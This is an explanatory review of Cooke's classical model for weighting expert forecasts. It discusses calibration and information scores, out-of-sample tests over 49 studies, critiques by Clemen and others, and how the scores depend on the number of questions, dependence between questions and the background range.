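*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions about subjects such as volcanoes, invasive carp and food prices after Brexit. The most common number of questions per study was ten.

Only 140 of the 530 experts had an accuracy of at least 0.05. Most studies had one or two such experts, and the highest and lowest accuracy in a study usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) shows that the outcomes clustered at the very low and very high percentiles of the experts' distributions, so overconfidence was common.

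Hanea and Nane warn that the chi-square approximation is poor for ten questions, but the approximation error cannot explain so many failures. By direct calculation, an expert with correct probabilities would score below 0.05 on only about 3% of sets of ten independent questions.

To test whether these differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If experts differed only by chance, a study's real average accuracy should exceed 95% of its shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues also take this as evidence against weighting experts equally. That conclusion is less secure, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure the differences well.

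Nane and Cooke compared several ways of using the same experts' judgements. The table shows accuracy and information averaged over the studies, and the error of a typical study as a percentage of the true value. The figures come from the same questions that were used to set the weights, which favours the weighted combination.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Information | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
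| Equal weights | 0.31 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Classical model, best cutoff | 0.50 | 1.26 | 74% |
| Single expert with the closest medians | 0.15 | 1.96 | 54% |

The classical model improved both statistical accuracy and information here. Its extra information corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide as those of the equal-weight combination. The experts whose medians were closest to the true values had the narrowest distributions and the worst statistical accuracy, so they did not judge their remaining uncertainty realistically.

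### Performance on new questions

A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of each study's questions, scored the combinations on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The performance-weighted combination had a higher product than the equal-weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its average accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but its higher information more than made up for this.

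The gap in accuracy is hard to interpret, because a study with ten questions leaves only two for each test. With two questions, a forecaster with correct probabilities has an expected accuracy of 0.56, while one with correct medians and ranges that always contain the true value has 0.65. Part of equal weights' advantage in accuracy could therefore come from ranges that are too wide.

A more basic objection is that the test uses the same product that the method uses to set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that this may have favoured Cooke's method in earlier comparisons. Replying to a related criticism in *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) said that weights derived from a score need not perform best under that score, and gave an example in which they did not.

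The errors of the medians provide a check that doesn't depend on the formula. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equal-weight combination, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted one. Most of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by about another 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

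Robert Clemen questioned the method's performance on new questions in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in five. Cooke instead split 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke suggested that leaving out one question is biased against the method, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on that question just before the combined forecast is tested on it. The later analysis of 49 studies used splits that leave out more than one question, but some of this effect may remain because its test sets were small.

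### Dependence on the number and choice of questions

As in the Ebola study, the p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the fault. Suppose 20% of outcomes fall in each outer bin and 30% in each inner bin. The accuracy is 0.10 with ten questions and 0.006 with twenty, though the expert is equally overconfident in both cases. Similarly, the equal-weight combinations had an average accuracy of 0.31 on all the questions but 0.54 on the small test sets, even though equal weights involve no fitting.

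Analysts can compare studies of different sizes by keeping the observed shares and replacing N in the formula with the number of questions in the smaller study. This makes the scores comparable but no more precise. Cooke reports that removing one of ten questions often changes the combination's accuracy by a factor of two or three.

Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between acceptable scores. They compare two experts who gave identical 90% ranges but scored 0.83 and 0.39. The scores differ only because four of the second expert's medians exactly equal the answers, and the formula counts those answers as falling below the median. If the two experts were equally informative, the first would still get about twice the weight of the second.

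The p-value also assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same economy, one unexpected recession can put all their answers in the same bin. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts with correct probabilities and found that dependence could put up to 68% of them below the 5% threshold. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18–21 questions carried only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. Dependence between questions may therefore explain part of the high failure rate in the 49 studies, but how much is unknown.

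### Dependence on the background range

For most questions, the background runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, extended by 10% of that distance at each end. One expert's extreme answer can therefore change every expert's information score.

The effect on the weights can be large. On a range of 0 to 100, percentile values of 40, 50 and 60 have an information score 2.1 times that of 30, 50 and 70. If another expert's answer stretches the range to 0 to 1,000, the scores rise to 3.29 and 2.68, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Two equally accurate experts who gave these values would then get almost equal weights, although neither changed their answers. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the supplement to the 49-study analysis, acknowledges that a wide background range suppresses differences between experts and that information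 scores cannot be compared across studies.

### Whether the product is proper

Clemen also asked whether the weights reward an expert for honesty on each question. The supplement makes the weaker claim that, with a positive cutoff, the product is asymptotically strictly proper. This means that over a long run of questions, an expert maximises the expected score only by stating probabilities that match their true beliefs on average.

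With ten questions, a small incentive to exaggerate confidence can remain. Suppose outcomes are independent and normal, an expert's correct percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 on a background range of 0 to 100, and the cutoff is too low to matter. Reporting 41, 50 and 59 instead lowers expected accuracy from 0.44 to 0.42 but raises information from 1.15 to 1.24, so the expected product rises by about 2%.

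Because the rule concerns averages, opposite errors on different questions can also cancel, as they do for the unfocused forecaster in the 2007 simulation.

### Bias and narrow ranges

A low accuracy score does not show what an expert got wrong. If all ten outcomes fall between an expert's 5th percentile and median, the expert's values are too high and the accuracy is 0.001. If another expert has three outcomes below the 5th percentile, two between the 5th percentile and the median, two between the median and the 95th percentile, and three above the 95th, the ranges are too narrow and the accuracy is 0.002. Both experts get almost no weight, although they need different corrections.

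The four counts distinguish these cases until the analyst reduces them to a p-value. Nane and Cooke measured bias separately, as the difference between 50% and the share of outcomes above the expert's medians. This difference was exactly zero for 70 of 526 experts. They also tried an accuracy test based on a version of the CRPS, but that version treats PIT values of 0.4 and 0.6 alike, so it cannot detect this kind of bias.

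### Multiplying width and adding it

Nane and Cooke defend the product by arguing that ordinary proper scores let sharpness make up for poor calibration. In their example, two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days. It rains exactly as often as the first expert states. For the second expert, it rains on 1% of the days in every group with a stated probability below 50% and on 99% of the days in every group above 50%. The second expert is badly miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 2.

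The second expert's better score is defensible, however, because this expert separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Both experts issue the same set of probabilities, so they are equally sharp and the second expert's advantage is in discrimination.

Cooke (2022) makes a similar complaint about the interval score in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. For an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who gives the single point 0.5 as a 40% interval scores 0.83, which is better because lower scores are better. But the score penalizes a miss more heavily at the 90% level, and Cooke notes that the same point given as a 90% interval would score 5. Forecast hubs prevent comparisons across levels by fixing the levels in advance.

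Very different experts can have the same product of accuracy and information. An expert with an accuracy of 0.8 and information of 0.5 scores 0.4, as does one with an accuracy of 0.2 and information of 2, although the second expert's ranges would be only about a fifth as wide. A user needs to see both factors to decide which expert is more useful.

Accuracy also ignores how far an outcome lies outside the range. In the example with ten percentages, the four experts' average interval scores are 98, 148, 168 and 198, so the expert with no weight has the best (lowest) score. The narrower ranges lie far from the answers 3 and 97. If those two answers had been 39 and 61, the third expert's interval score would have fallen from 168 to 24, the best of the four, but that expert's accuracy, information and product would not have changed.
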